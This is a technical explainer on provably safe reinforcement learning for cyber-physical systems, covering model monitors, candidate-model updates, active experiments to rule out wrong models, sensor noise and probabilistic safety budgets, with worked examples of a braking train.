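*Safe AI for CPS* uses the same construction for a car behind a static obstacle, with A + dmax and B − dmax in the guard. The printed guard leaves out the obstacle's position, although the controller monitor derived from the model includes it. The printed model monitor also treats d as known. A train has no sensor for d, so its monitor has to check whether some permitted d is consistent with the measurements. It can calculate d as (v⁺ − v)/t⁺ − a⁺, compare the result with D, and check that the distance covered equals the average speed times the elapsed time.

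That last condition depends on d being constant within the cycle. If the real disturbance fluctuates within a cycle but never exceeds D, the safety argument still holds, since it uses only d ≤ D at each instant, but the monitor could reject the transition and remove the model from the candidate set. Engineers who expect such fluctuations need a plant that lets d vary during the cycle and a matching monitor.

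### Covering a range of braking rates

Disturbance terms can also close the gaps between exact candidates, such as the one between B = 2 and B = 1. Suppose the engineers instead use B = 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, each with a disturbance of up to 0.5 on the brakes. These models cover the ranges 3 to 4, 2 to 3 and 1 to 2 m/s², so three proofs are enough for every constant braking rate from 1 to 4 m/s².

Suppose the true braking rate is 1.5 m/s² and a train starts braking at 10 m/s with 60 m left. After one second, it measures a speed of 8.5 m/s with 50.75 m left. Only the model for 1 to 2 m/s² permits that measurement, and the train continues with a valid proof. But this model allows the rate to change within its range from cycle to cycle, so its guard has to use 1 m/s². At that rate, the train would need 64.6 m to be allowed to accelerate, so it must brake. A model with a rate of exactly 1.5 m/s² would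 require only 46.25 m and would permit acceleration.

Narrower ranges would reduce this loss, but the engineers would need more of them. A range that is too narrow would also exclude the ordinary variation of real brakes.

### Tighter bounds and moving obstacles

Proofs often use a worst-case value where a better estimate is available. Fulton and Platzer's approximation update replaces such values with the first few terms of a series. For example, suppose that with air resistance, the train under power follows v′ = A − kv, with A = 2 m/s² and k = 0.1 per second. If the train starts at 10 m/s, a worst-case analysis ignores drag and allows for a speed of 12 m/s after one second. But the train initially accelerates at only 2 − 1 = 1 m/s², and drag increases as it speeds up, so after one second its speed is at most 11 m/s and it has covered at most 10.5 m. If the brakes decelerate the train at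 1 m/s², the distance the guard requires falls from 83 m to 71 m.

A shortened series is not always a safe bound, so this update adds a step to each branch of the proof to check the bound. For example, at 30 m/s, drag exceeds the engine's pull and the train slows even under power. The same approximation predicts 29 m/s after one second, but the true speed is about 29.048 m/s, so the added step would fail. With one more term, the series gives 29.05 m/s, which is again a valid upper bound.

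Other updates change the kind of motion in the model. A robot's sensors may detect an obstacle without determining whether it will stand still, move in a straight line or move back and forth. Fulton and Platzer treat this uncertainty about what an object is as uncertainty about which candidate model is correct. In one of their tests, a pedestrian either keeps walking along the sidewalk or enters the crosswalk at some point between its edges.

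In their example of an update from a static to a moving obstacle, the obstacle at (x, y) travels in a circle. The controller then has to keep its distance from the whole circle, wherever the obstacle is. If the obstacle is at (3, 0) and circles the origin, a robot at (−4, 0) is 7 m from the obstacle but only 1 m from the circle, and the guard uses the 1 m distance. This is conservative, but the controller does not have to predict when the obstacle will arrive.

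The proof needs what Fulton and Platzer call differential cuts, which first prove that some fact stays true throughout the motion and then use it as an assumption. For the circle, the fact is that x² + y² stays constant. The update inserts the cuts before the first step on each branch that deals with differential equations.

The published paper gives the equations as x′ = −y and y′ = −x, but a circle requires y′ = x. The printed equations keep x² − y² constant, so an obstacle starting at (3, 0) would follow a hyperbola and never return. KeYmaera X would reveal this error, because the differential cut for x² + y² has no proof under the printed equations. If the equations described a circle but the real obstacle moved in a straight line, the proof would succeed and only observation could reveal the error.

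### Combining updates

Engineers can apply updates in sequence. For the candidate models in the cruise control test, a noise update first put the unknown multiplier p into the equation for acceleration, and parameter instantiation then assigned values to p.

In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer propose applying all available updates to all available models up to some fixed number of rounds. The designers then no longer have to write down the accurate model m* themselves. It is enough that some sequence of updates leads to it from a model they did write:

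vₙ(… v₁(v₀(m₀)) …) = m*.

This is a weaker assumption, but the sequence has to be short enough for the process to reach m* before it stops. The designers must also have foreseen each kind of deviation, because every update in the sequence corresponds to one.

The number of models grows quickly. If five updates each produce one new model from each model added in the previous round, three rounds turn a single model into 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156. Evaluating that many monitors takes little computation. The bigger problem is that all 156 guards and initial conditions apply at the start.

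Updates can also leave the robot without an action that is safe under every candidate. Standing still outside the circle is safe if the obstacle is static or moves along the circle, but an obstacle that moves in a straight line can run into a stationary robot. An engineer who generates candidates automatically therefore still has to prove that one fallback action is safe under all of them.

### Learning the equations from data

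All these updates need a model to start from except Learn Linear Dynamics, which takes only recorded data and a safety constraint. Fulton and Platzer describe three steps:

1. Search exhaustively through a space of differential equations for a set that agrees with the recorded observations.
2. Solve the equations, and use the solutions to compute a controller and initial conditions that enforce the safety constraint.
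3. Produce a proof script that splits the controller into its possible choices and solves the equations on each branch.

The train's record might show speeds of 10, 8 and 6 m/s at one-second intervals under braking, then 8 m/s after a second under power. A search through equations of the form v′ = c, with c from a list of values for each command, would find c = −2 for braking and c = 2 for acceleration. The solutions are v + ct for speed and x + vt + ct²/2 for position. They give a stopping distance of v²/4, from which the usual guard follows. The proof has one branch for braking and one for accelerating, and each leaves an inequality between polynomials to prove.

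The method depends on computers being able to decide such inequalities. Fulton and Platzer therefore restrict it to differential equations whose solutions lie in a decidable part of real arithmetic, which covers only some linear equations. Constant acceleration qualifies because its solutions are polynomials. Air resistance proportional to speed produces exponentials, and circular motion produces sines and cosines, so both fall outside polynomial arithmetic even though their equations are linear. Fulton and Platzer cite an obstacle moving in a circle as evidence that their library can sometimes produce nonlinear systems, but the obstacle's equations are linear and only its path is curved.

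Fulton and Platzer also compare Learn Linear Dynamics with work by Sadraddini and Belta, which they say provides formal guarantees for identifying a model from data and constructing a controller for it. They say Learn Linear Dynamics differs because it works in continuous time and produces a proof that a computer can check, but that it does not handle the full class of linear equations.

### Fitting the data and covering reality

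The proof from Learn Linear Dynamics shows that the controller is safe if the world follows the learned equations. The evidence for those equations is that they agree with past observations, but an accurate model also has to permit responses that nobody has recorded yet.

Suppose a record contains only one second of braking, in which the train slowed from 10 to 8 m/s. The equation v′ = −2 fits, and so does v′ = −0.223v, under which the braking force fades as the train slows. From 10 m/s, the first equation gives a stopping distance of 25 m and the second almost 45 m. Learn Linear Dynamics would not return the second equation, because its solution is exponential. It would return v′ = −2 with a correct proof, but if the second equation describes the train, the train could overrun by almost 20 m.

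More data would distinguish these two equations, but no amount of data can fully solve the problem. Platzer notes that even countably infinitely many experiments could not try every action in every state of a physical system. Engineers have to assume some connection between the states they have tested and those they haven't.

*Learning and Verifying Conformant Data Driven Models for Cyber Physical Systems*, a research project's poster, reports on models that predict blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. The researchers found that those learned from clinical trials were "dangerously flawed", and they warn that using such a model in an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically, could kill the patient.

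Engineers can also learn hybrid automata, which switch between several modes with different equations. García Soto, Henzinger and Schilling (2021) construct such automata from time series with a given precision. The precision measures how closely the automaton matches the recorded series, so it does not bound the error in a future run. According to the diabetes project's poster, learning these models is NP-hard for linear dynamics with noisy measurements, even when the number of modes is known. The poster's algorithm takes time that is linear in the number of data points but exponential in other respects.

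The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) identifies the lack of provable guarantees as a limit on the use of learned models in control. It proposes building known physical properties, such as conservation of energy, into the learning process. For the train, this could exclude a model in which the brakes add energy. Such a restriction is useful because it comes from physics and also applies to untested states, but it still allows many wrong braking rates.

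A disturbance term D can cover the remaining error, but for the proof to cover the train, D has to bound what the brakes can do. The largest deviation in a sample does not establish that bound. Suppose fifty test brakings gave rates between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s². A model with B = 2 and D = 0.2 permits all fifty. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next braking is weaker than all fifty is 1 in 51, or about 2%, and the chance that at least one of the next hundred is weaker is two in three. In rain, the test results would be an even less reliable guide. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer reject ignoring disturbances that occur with a probability of only 5%, because one may still occur during a long drive.

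Adding a learned model to the candidate set does not let the train go faster if the engineers also keep the cautious model, which allows any braking rate from 1 to 4 m/s². The cautious model's guard still limits the train's speed, however well the learned model predicts. To use the data to go faster, the engineers have to replace the cautious model with narrower ones, such as the three ranges of 1 m/s² each. The train's safety then depends on those ranges leaving no gap and on the true rate staying inside one of them.

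## How can a controller choose actions that rule out wrong models?

The basic algorithm lets the reinforcement learning agent choose any permitted action, and the agent chooses actions to earn reward rather than to gain information. The controller learned the train's braking rate only because the strictest guard permitted nothing but braking. With more track ahead, an agent rewarded for speed would have accelerated, and the controller would have learned nothing about the brakes.

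### Telling in advance which actions will inform

Fulton and Platzer define a distinguishing action as one that distinguishes a wrong model m from the accurate model m*, meaning that m is in the candidate set before the action and not after it. This condition can only be checked after the action, but a controller has to choose the action beforehand, without knowing which candidate is m*.

A controller can compare the candidate models' predictions and choose an action for which two models predict different next states. The measured state can match at most one of the two predictions, so the controller can rule out at least one model whatever the train does.

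This argument works only if each model predicts a single outcome. Suppose one candidate has a braking rate of 2 m/s² and another 2.5 m/s², each with a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s² either way. After one second of braking from 10 m/s, the first permits speeds of 7.5 to 8.5 m/s and the second 7 to 8 m/s. Their central predictions differ, but a reading of 7.8 m/s fits both. With such models, an action is certain to rule one out only if their ranges of permitted outcomes don't overlap.

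### Insisting on an experiment

Fulton and Platzer's active version of µlearning gives every model a prediction method, which takes the current state, an action and a duration and returns the expected next state. They describe the algorithm in words, without a listing. In outline, it changes step 3 of the basic algorithm:

```
3. for each allowed action, compute the prediction of every model in M
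   tests := the allowed actions for which at least two predictions differ
   with probability r, if there are any tests:
       action := the agent's choice from tests
   otherwise:
       action := the agent's choice from allowed
```

The number r is the elimination rate. Reinforcement learning agents already divide their time between exploiting the actions that have earned the most reward and exploring others. Fulton and Platzer add a third option, eliminating models. The controller tests models using only allowed actions, so the safety theorem holds for any r.

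A high rate can waste time. Suppose the train is travelling at 10 m/s with 200 m left, its true braking rate is 2 m/s², and all three candidates remain. It could brake for one second to identify its braking rate and then accelerate for three, reaching 14 m/s after 42 m. It could also accelerate straight away. After three seconds it would be travelling at 16 m/s with 161 m left, and the guard for B = 1 would require 179 m, so it would have to brake. One second later it would also be travelling at 14 m/s and know its braking rate, but it would have covered 54 m. Braking early would therefore leave the train 12 m further back with no benefit, because the strictest guard would have forced the same experiment anyway.

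Wrong models are harder to rule out in the cruise control example. The unknown multiplier p acts on the commanded acceleration, so a command of zero has the same result for every p. Suppose a car starts at the same speed as the one in front, at the smallest gap the strictest guard permits. The controller can hold that gap forever with zero commands, but it will then never get evidence that the car's brakes would allow a smaller one. Braking occasionally can provide that evidence, which is worth the lost reward.

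### When only the accurate model remains

Fulton and Platzer prove that an active process that continues indefinitely eliminates every candidate except m* with probability 1, provided that in every state, for each wrong model, some action is safe under all candidates and distinguishes that model from m*.

The proof counts successful experiments. Let k be the number of wrong models at the start. While any of them remains, the condition supplies a suitable action, so the candidate set shrinks in each cycle with probability at least r. Every success removes at least one wrong model and never removes m*. A wrong model can therefore survive n cycles only if fewer than k of them were successes, and the probability of this is at most

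Σ C(n, j) · rʲ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1.

The factor C(n, j) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose which j of the n cycles succeed. It is missing from the formula in Fulton and Platzer's preprint, and the omission makes a large difference to the result. With three wrong models, an elimination rate of 0.3 and 20 cycles, the corrected sum is

0.0008 + 0.0068 + 0.0278 ≈ 0.035,

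or about 3.5%, while the printed formula gives 0.13%. The theorem itself survives, because C(n, j) grows no faster than nʲ while (1 − r)ⁿ shrinks exponentially, so the corrected sum still tends to zero. The same reasoning gives an average waiting time of at most k/r cycles, which is 10 in this example and 60 at an elimination rate of 0.05.

The condition is hard to meet. Even the train fails it, because a stationary train stays where it is under every braking rate, and accelerating never distinguishes the models. With enough track, the controller can still distinguish them by accelerating first and braking a second later. It would therefore be enough for the proof to assume that, from any state, a distinguishing action follows within some fixed number of cycles with at least some fixed probability. But active µlearning looks only one cycle ahead, so it finds no tests for a stationary train,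 and whether the train ever moves depends on the agent's reward.

### An experiment that blocks a better one

Looking one cycle ahead can also make a controller choose the wrong experiment. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer call it perhaps surprising that active experimentation doesn't always converge to an optimal set of models, and in 2019 they gave a counterexample:

`x ≥ 0 and t = 0 → [(((?t = 0; x := 1) ∪ x := 0); {x′ = F, t′ = 1})*] x ≥ 0`

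The three candidates have F = 0, F = 5 and F = x. The controller sets x to 1 or to 0, and then x changes at the rate F. The test t = 0 applies only to the option x := 1, because a semicolon binds more tightly than ∪ in this notation. (The innermost brackets, which the original leaves out, make this visible.) The clock t starts at zero and nothing ever resets it, so x := 1 is available in the first cycle and never again, while x := 0 is always available. Both actions are safe under all three models, since x never becomes negative. One second after each action, the models predict these values of x:

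| Action | F = 0 | F = 5 | F = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x := 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| x := 1 | 1 | 6 | about 2.72 |

Suppose F = 0 is the true model. If the controller starts with x := 0, it measures 0 and removes F = 5. F = x also predicted 0, because a quantity that grows in proportion to its size stays at zero if it starts there. The controller can now only repeat x := 0, for which the two remaining models always predict the same result. If it had started with x := 1, it would have measured 1 and removed both wrong models at once.

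Both choices count as active experiments, because each removes at least one model. A controller that removes some model whenever it can may therefore end up with more candidates than necessary. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because the theorem's condition fails once the clock has moved.

In this example, the controller could choose by comparing how many candidate models each action leaves in the worst case. The action x := 1 always leaves one, and x := 0 may leave two. This comparison doesn't help with the stationary train, because neither of its actions rules out any candidates in the next cycle.

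Fulton and Platzer nevertheless report that the heuristic was effective on their examples. Their experiments compare µlearning with justified speculative control, but they don't compare the active version with the basic one or report how many cycles it took to remove the wrong models. It is therefore unclear how much the active choice contributes.

### Planning an experiment several steps ahead

Control engineers study a closely related problem under the name active model discrimination. They use it to identify which fault a machine has, for instance, or what another driver intends to do. Ding, Harirchi and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Input Design for Affine Model Discrimination with Applications in Intention-Aware Vehicles*, look for a whole sequence of inputs after which only one model can still fit the measurements. Their models are affine, which means that the next state is a weighted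 sum of the current state, the inputs and the noise, plus a constant. In simplified form, with H for the number of steps, their problem is:

```
minimise the cost J(u) over input sequences u = u(0), …, u(H−1)
such that for every pair of models i and j, and for all permitted
initial states, outside influences and noise:
  1. the states that the controller answers for stay within their limits
  2. at some step k ≤ H, the outputs differ: |zᵢ(k) − zⱼ(k)| ≥ ε
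```

The objective J might be the total size of the inputs, so that minimizing it makes the experiment disturb normal operation as little as possible. The number ε is the smallest difference that counts as a separation.

This method easily handles both cases that defeat a one-step rule. In the counterexample, condition 2 rules out starting with x := 0 because that choice never separates F = 0 from F = x. In the other case, a stationary train with 10 m of track accelerates and then brakes. After two seconds it has moved 1.5, 2 or 2.5 m, depending on its braking rate, which separates all three models.

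Ding and colleagues split the problem into two levels. The inner level takes a fixed input sequence and finds the initial state and noise that bring the outputs of two models as close together as possible. The outer level searches for the sequence with the lowest objective value for which even this smallest difference is at least ε for every pair of models. They then replace the inner level with the conditions for its optimum, which turns the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program that standard software can solve.

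As in the example of the car and the obstacle, the order of "for every" and "there is" matters. An earlier, conservative formulation required one fixed step at which the outputs differ for all possible noise. Ding and colleagues let the step depend on the noise, so smaller inputs are enough. In a test with five models, two steps and inputs between −2 and 2, their smallest separating sequence had a total size of 0.074, against 1.359 for the conservative method. Computing it took 75.28 seconds, against 1.55 for the conservative method. Ding and colleagues cut their time to 36.51 seconds by first setting aside the pairs of models that every permitted input separates.

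That is too slow for a train that decides once a second, but the computation is meant to run offline. More candidate models would make it even harder, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Three rounds of updates could generate 156 models, which would form 12,090 pairs.

µlearning could use such a plan only if each step also passed the controller monitors of all the remaining candidates. Condition 1 keeps the system within its limits for only H steps, so a train could end the plan short of e but already be unable to stop in time.

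A controller can also revise its plan as measurements arrive. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) compares methods that compute a new input at every step with one that fixes the whole sequence in advance. In one of its simulations, the methods performed almost equally well because the models differed enough, and the noise was small enough, that nearly any input would distinguish the models. Much the same was true of the train with 200 m of track.

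Other work designs inputs for different goals. *Input Design for Model Discrimination and Fault Detection via Convex Relaxation* (2013) requires only a chosen minimum probability that a statistical test will keep the correct model and reject all the others. *Optimal Bayesian Affine Estimator and Active Learning for the Wiener Model* (2025) designs inputs to reduce estimation error instead of separating a list of models, which would suit a braking rate that could have any value within a range.

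*A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (2026) searches for the input that makes the outputs of two models differ as much as possible. For longer lists, it proposes a knockout tournament in which the models could be seeded by their fit to a first experiment, their complexity and expert opinion. Ding and colleagues do the opposite and look for the smallest sufficient input. For brakes, the difference is largest at high speed, where the experiment also needs the most room. From 20 m/s, the three candidate trains need 50, 100 and 200 m to stop.

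### Experiments that a wrong model forbids

A wrong model can prevent a controller from taking the action that would refute it. Suppose the train's brakes actually slow it at 2 m/s², and the engineers add a candidate model in which the rate drops to 0.5 m/s² above 15 m/s. The two models make the same predictions up to 15 m/s, so the train must go faster to refute the wrong one. At 14 m/s, accelerating is safe under the accurate model if 79 m of track are left. Under the added model, it is safe only if 102.25 m are left, because the brakes would be weak between 16 and 15 m/s.

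With 150 m left and no stricter candidate in the set, the train can accelerate to 16 m/s and then brake for a second. If its speed then reads 14 m/s instead of 15.5 m/s, the controller can remove the added candidate. With 90 m left, the train is not allowed to run this test. Delaying an experiment, which saved the train 12 m earlier, can therefore also lose the only chance to run it. If the candidate's guard never lets the train exceed 15 m/s anywhere on its route, no permitted action can refute the model, and it stays in the set permanently.

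Keeping a wrong model in the set doesn't make the controller less safe, but it may prevent useful actions. In the counterexample it prevents none, because F = x permits exactly the same actions as F = 0. An experiment is therefore worth running only if it could remove a model whose guard blocks a useful action. This is a better criterion than the number of models the experiment removes. Fulton and Platzer similarly describe the aim of their tests as finding a minimal safety constraint.

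The loss can also be total. With the original three candidates, suppose a train is standing 2.5 m before e. Accelerating for one second moves it 1 m and brings it to 2 m/s. It then needs another 2 m to stop if B = 1, or 1 m if B = 2, for a total of 3 m or 2 m. Moving is therefore unsafe under the model with B = 1, so the controller keeps the train stationary and cannot test the brakes. If B = 2 is true, the train will stand there forever even though it could safely go 2 m further.

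The controller is stuck partly because its list of actions is short. If the engineers add a gentle acceleration of 0.5 m/s², one second of it moves the train 25 cm forward and brings it to 0.5 m/s. Even with B = 1, the train can then stop within another 12.5 cm, so the attempt is safe under every candidate model. If B = 2, the train stops after braking for 6.25 cm. That rules out both other models and leaves almost 2.19 m of track, enough for the full acceleration that was forbidden before. But a gentler experiment produces smaller differences between the models' predictions. Here the three predicted stopping distances are 12.5, 6.25 and about 3.1 cm, and the train's sensors have to distinguish them.

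## How are models ruled out when measurements are noisy?

No sensor distinguishes such values perfectly, and Fulton and Platzer's algorithm fails quickly when readings are inexact. After one second of braking from 10 m/s, the models with braking rates B = 4, 2 and 1 m/s² predict speeds of 6, 8 and 9 m/s. If the true rate is 2 m/s² but the speedometer shows 8.4 m/s, an exact model monitor rejects all three models, including the accurate one.

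The obvious fix is to rule out a model only if its prediction differs from the measurement by more than a set tolerance. If the speedometer reads 8.4 m/s and is never off by more than 0.5 m/s, the true speed is between 7.9 and 8.9 m/s, and only B = 2 is consistent with that range. If it can be off by 1 m/s, the range is 7.4 to 9.4 m/s. Both B = 2 and B = 1 are then possible, so the train has to keep braking under the guard for B = 1. A less accurate sensor therefore delays the removal of wrong models. Too small a tolerance is worse, because it can rule out the accurate model.

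### Monitors that allow for sensor error

This calculation treated the starting speed of 10 m/s as exact, although it came from the same speedometer. Mitsch and Platzer allow for errors at both ends. Their monitor accepts a pair of readings ŷ and ŷ⁺ if

there is a true value y within Δ of ŷ, and a run of (ctrl; plant) from y to some y⁺ within Δ of ŷ⁺,

where Δ is the largest error the sensor can make. For the train's speed, this reduces to |v̂⁺ − v̂ − a⁺t⁺| ≤ 2Δ. With Δ = 0.5, the train may have started at 9.5 m/s, so B = 1 allows a true speed of 8.5 m/s after one second, which fits the reading of 8.4. An error of 0.5 m/s in each of two readings has the same effect as an error of 1 m/s in one.

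As with the exact monitors, a theorem prover turns this condition into plain arithmetic beforehand. For a model of train control, this took about 11 seconds, including the check of the safety proof, and produced a formula with 206 operators. For a robot that avoids collisions, it took about half an hour, and the formula had 10,980 operators.

A model stays if at least one possible true speed explains the readings, but the controller may take an action only if it is safe for every possible true speed. Mitsch and Platzer call a controller contraction-safe if, whenever the invariant holds for all values within Δ of one reading, it also holds for all values within Δ of the next. They prove that such a controller keeps the true state inside the invariant as long as the monitor accepts each pair of readings.

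Contraction safety is hard to achieve when each reading is judged on its own. Suppose B = 2 and the speedometer shows 10 m/s. The true speed may be 10.5 m/s, at which the train needs 27.6 m to stop. If it brakes fully for one second, it covers 9.5 m and slows to 8.5 m/s, but the speedometer may now show 9 m/s. Taken alone, that reading allows a true speed of 9.5 m/s and a stopping distance of 22.6 m. Adding the 9.5 m already covered, the total distance needed to stop appears to have risen from 27.6 m to 32.1 m, even though the train braked as hard as it could.

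Mitsch and Platzer's rolling state estimator solves this by remembering earlier readings. It carries the range of possible true values forward through the model and intersects it with the range that the new reading allows. In the example, under the model, the speed cannot exceed 8.5 m/s after braking, whatever the speedometer shows, and the total stays at 27.6 m.

Remembering earlier readings also lets the monitor rule out wrong models sooner. Suppose the train brakes for another second and the speedometer shows 6.5 m/s. The last two readings differ by 1.9 m/s. With B = 1, the speed falls by 1 m/s in that second and sensor error can add up to 1 m/s to the difference, so a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings keeps the model. But the reading has fallen by 3.5 m/s since the start, and B = 1 with sensor error allows a fall of at most 3 m/s. A monitor that remembers the first reading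 therefore rules out the model, and the train is allowed to accelerate one second later than it would be with a perfect speedometer.

A monitor without memory can miss small deviations that add up. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, an aircraft measures the constant speed of another aircraft. The pairwise monitor accepts a slow drift for two steps and reacts only when a single change exceeds 2Δ. Over n steps, the undetected deviation can reach 2Δ(n + 1).

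In simulations of train control with noisy sensors, the monitor never accepted a step that violated the model, but it raised false alarms on about 2% of the steps that complied. If false alarms occurred independently at this rate in µlearning, it would rule out the accurate model in about 64% of 50-step runs.

### From a list of models to a bound

Many sensors have no maximum error, so a guarantee that relies on them has to be probabilistic. Engineers usually describe sensor noise by a normal (Gaussian) distribution, in which large errors are rare but possible. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, about one reading in three is off by more than 0.5 m/s, so the monitor described above would soon remove the accurate model.

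A finite list of models is also a clumsy way to describe continuous unknowns, since ten values for each of four parameters already make 10,000 models. A single broad candidate, such as "B is at least 1", avoids the long list, but a train that brakes at 2 m/s² is consistent with it, so the candidate is never ruled out and its restrictions remain.

Feng and colleagues solve both problems by turning the fixed number in the broad candidate into a variable. The model says that B is at least b, and the controller may raise b whenever the measurements justify it. Raising b from 1 to 1.5 rules out every braking rate in between at once. In simplified form, a specification for the train is:

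```
unknown:     B
bound:       b ≤ B
controller:  brake ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v+AT)²/(2b) ≤ e); accelerate)
plant:       v′ = −B when braking, v′ = A when accelerating
invariant:   b > 0 and x + v²/(2b) ≤ e
safe:        x ≤ e
```

The plant contains the unknown B but not its bound b, because what is known about B does not affect the physics. The controller contains b in place of B. The safety property may contain unknowns but not bounds, because the definition of safety must not change as the controller learns.

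The invariant must depend on bounds monotonically, so that tightening a bound can make it easier to satisfy but never harder. The invariant above meets this condition because raising b shortens the stopping distance. An invariant that used an upper bound on B would not meet it. If that bound were tightened from 4 m/s² to 2 m/s², the calculated stopping distance would double, and a state that had counted as safe would become unsafe solely because the bound had changed.

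In Feng and colleagues' version of this example, a commanded acceleration u produces a true acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The printed guard uses the upper bound on θ for every command, which is conservative for acceleration but overstates the effect of gentle braking. Suppose θ is between 0.5 and 2, φ is zero, the strongest braking command is −1 m/s² and a cycle lasts one second. At 10 m/s with 100 m left, the guard permits a command of −0.5 m/s² because it calculates a stopping distance of 90.5 m. If θ is actually 0.5, the train needs 104.9 m to stop. The guard should use the lower bound on θ for negative commands. None of the four case studies uses this model.

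### One proof for every value of the bound

A compiler turns the specification into formulas that engineers have to prove:

1. The assumptions, the bounds and the invariant together imply the safety property.
2. One pass through controller and plant preserves the invariant.
3. Whenever the invariant and the bounds hold, the controller permits at least one action.
4. The invariant is monotone in each bound.
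5. Every rule for computing a new bound gives a true bound, given the assumptions about the noise.

Because b is a symbol in these formulas, one set of proofs covers all its values. The third condition prevents the situation the car faced before the narrowing road. Fulton and Platzer assumed that a permitted action always exists, but here the engineers have to prove it.

The four case studies produced 32 of these formulas. KeYmaera X proved 27 automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour. Checking all the finished proofs takes about two minutes on a laptop.

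### A track with an unknown slope

An unknown can also be a function. On a hilly track, gravity adds an acceleration f(x) that depends on the train's position x. This acceleration is positive downhill, where it counteracts the brakes. The engineers assume that f never exceeds F and changes by at most k per metre. A measurement of f at one place gives a bound that holds only there, which Feng and colleagues call a local bound.

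To use it in the invariant, they add a variable y that starts as an upper bound on f(x) and grows at the rate y′ = kv. For each metre the train travels, y rises by k and f(x) rises by at most k, so y remains an upper bound. New measurements can lower y.

The stopping distance then takes two steps to calculate. Write D(v, r) = v²/(2r) for the distance a train at speed v needs when it slows at rate r. In the worst case, the brakes achieve B − F, and the train stops within D(v, B − F). Over that distance, f cannot exceed y + k·D(v, B − F). This gives a better estimate of the braking rate, and the invariant becomes

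x + D(v, B − min(F, y + k·D(v, B − F))) ≤ e.

Suppose B = 4 m/s², F = 3 m/s² and k = 0.0025 m/s² per metre, and the train is travelling at 30 m/s. The worst-case stopping distance is 450 m. If the track is known to be level at the train's position, so that y = 0, then f stays below 1.125 m/s² over those 450 m. The brakes therefore achieve at least 2.875 m/s², and the train stops within 157 m.

The proof that braking preserves the invariant depends on the sum y + k·D(v, B − F). As the train brakes, y rises at rate kv. The other term falls at least as fast, because the train slows at B − F or more. The limit on f that the controller calculated therefore never has to rise, and the rest of the argument is the same as for a constant braking rate.

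### Turning noisy readings into a bound

For the slope, each observation has the form ωᵢ = f(xᵢ) − ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is an independent error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Since f changes by at most k per metre, each reading implies

f(x) ≤ ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ.

The controller cannot compute the right-hand side, because it does not know ηᵢ. But it can combine several of these inequalities. Let λᵢ be non-negative weights that add up to one. The weighted average is

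f(x) ≤ Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + Σ λᵢηᵢ.

If the weights do not depend on the errors, the last sum has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ√(Σλᵢ²). Let z be the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

f(x) ≤ Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + zσ√(Σλᵢ²).

For ε = 10⁻⁷, z is about 5.2, so a single reading with σ = 0.5 needs a margin of 2.6. Averaging n readings with equal weights divides the margin by √n, so the mean of 25 readings needs a margin of 0.52.

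The same method works for the brakes, where k has no effect. Suppose the sensor measures deceleration with noise of σ = 0.5 m/s², and the readings, collected over several brakings, average 2 m/s². A single reading gives b = 2 − 2.6, which is negative and so useless. It takes seven readings to improve on the initial b = 1. With 25, b rises to 1.48, and with A = 2 m/s² the guard at 10 m/s falls from 83 m to just under 60 m. An exact measurement of the brakes would reduce it to 47 m.

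On the slope, using more readings can loosen the bound, because older ones come from further back. At 20 m/s, with one reading per second and the same k as before, equal weights on the last 14 readings add about 1.02 to their average (0.69 for noise and 0.33 for distance). With 25 readings, the total is 1.12. Feng and colleagues leave the choice of weights to an inference policy, a program that the agent can learn in the same way as its driving. Poor choices loosen the bounds but do not invalidate the guarantee.

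The bound relies on errors being independent with mean zero. Suppose the deceleration sensor always reads 0.3 m/s² too high. The mean of 25 readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², so the bias takes up three of the 5.2 standard deviations in the margin, and the probability of a false bound rises from one in ten million to 1.4%. Averaging more readings reduces the random error, and therefore the margin, but not the bias. With 100 readings, the margin is 0.26 m/s², which is less than the bias, and the bound is false about 79% of the time.

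### Spending a safety budget

Every statistical bound has some probability of being false, and a controller that computes thousands of bounds needs to limit the total. Feng and colleagues give the system a safety budget, and each inference is charged to it:

```
1. the inference policy selects readings, weights λ and a cost ε
   without seeing the values of the readings
2. the shield marks those readings as used
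3. if ε ≤ remaining budget: subtract ε and compute the new bound;
   keep it if it is tighter than the old one
4. the shield checks the agent's action with the current bounds
   and substitutes the fallback action if the check fails
5. carry out the action and return to step 1
```

If the budget runs out, the controller stops updating its bounds. Those bounds remain valid, and the controller can keep running indefinitely.

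A single inference at ε = 10⁻⁶ needs a margin of 4.75 standard deviations. Dividing that budget among a hundred inferences, at 10⁻⁸ each, raises the margin for each to 5.61 standard deviations, an increase of only 18%.

The policy must not see the values in step 1, or it could select favourable ones. Suppose a bound from a single reading is false 5% of the time. If the policy takes 25 readings and uses only the most favourable, the bound is false with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports only the one that succeeded. The shield also keeps the tightest of several bounds in step 3, but it counts the error probability of every bound towards the total allowed. At 5% each, 25 bounds would exceed that total.

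If readings could be reused in a later cycle, a policy could indirectly select them by value. Suppose favourable readings raise b, and the guard then permits the train to accelerate. The train's speed now depends on those readings, so a policy that reused them only when the train was moving fast would be selecting them by value, even though it never saw the values. The shield therefore allows each reading to be used in only one cycle. It may reuse old bounds freely, because their probability of error has already been counted.

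### The safety theorem

Feng and colleagues prove that if the system starts with a budget of ε, every state it reaches is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, however long it runs. The starting state must satisfy the assumptions, the bounds and the invariant.

The proof tracks the remaining budget. Suppose all current bounds are true and the invariant holds. A true new bound preserves the invariant by monotonicity, and the controller and plant preserve it by the second proof obligation. A cycle can therefore violate the invariant only if a new bound is false, which happens with probability at most the amount of budget the cycle uses. All cycles together use at most ε, so the total probability of failure is at most ε.

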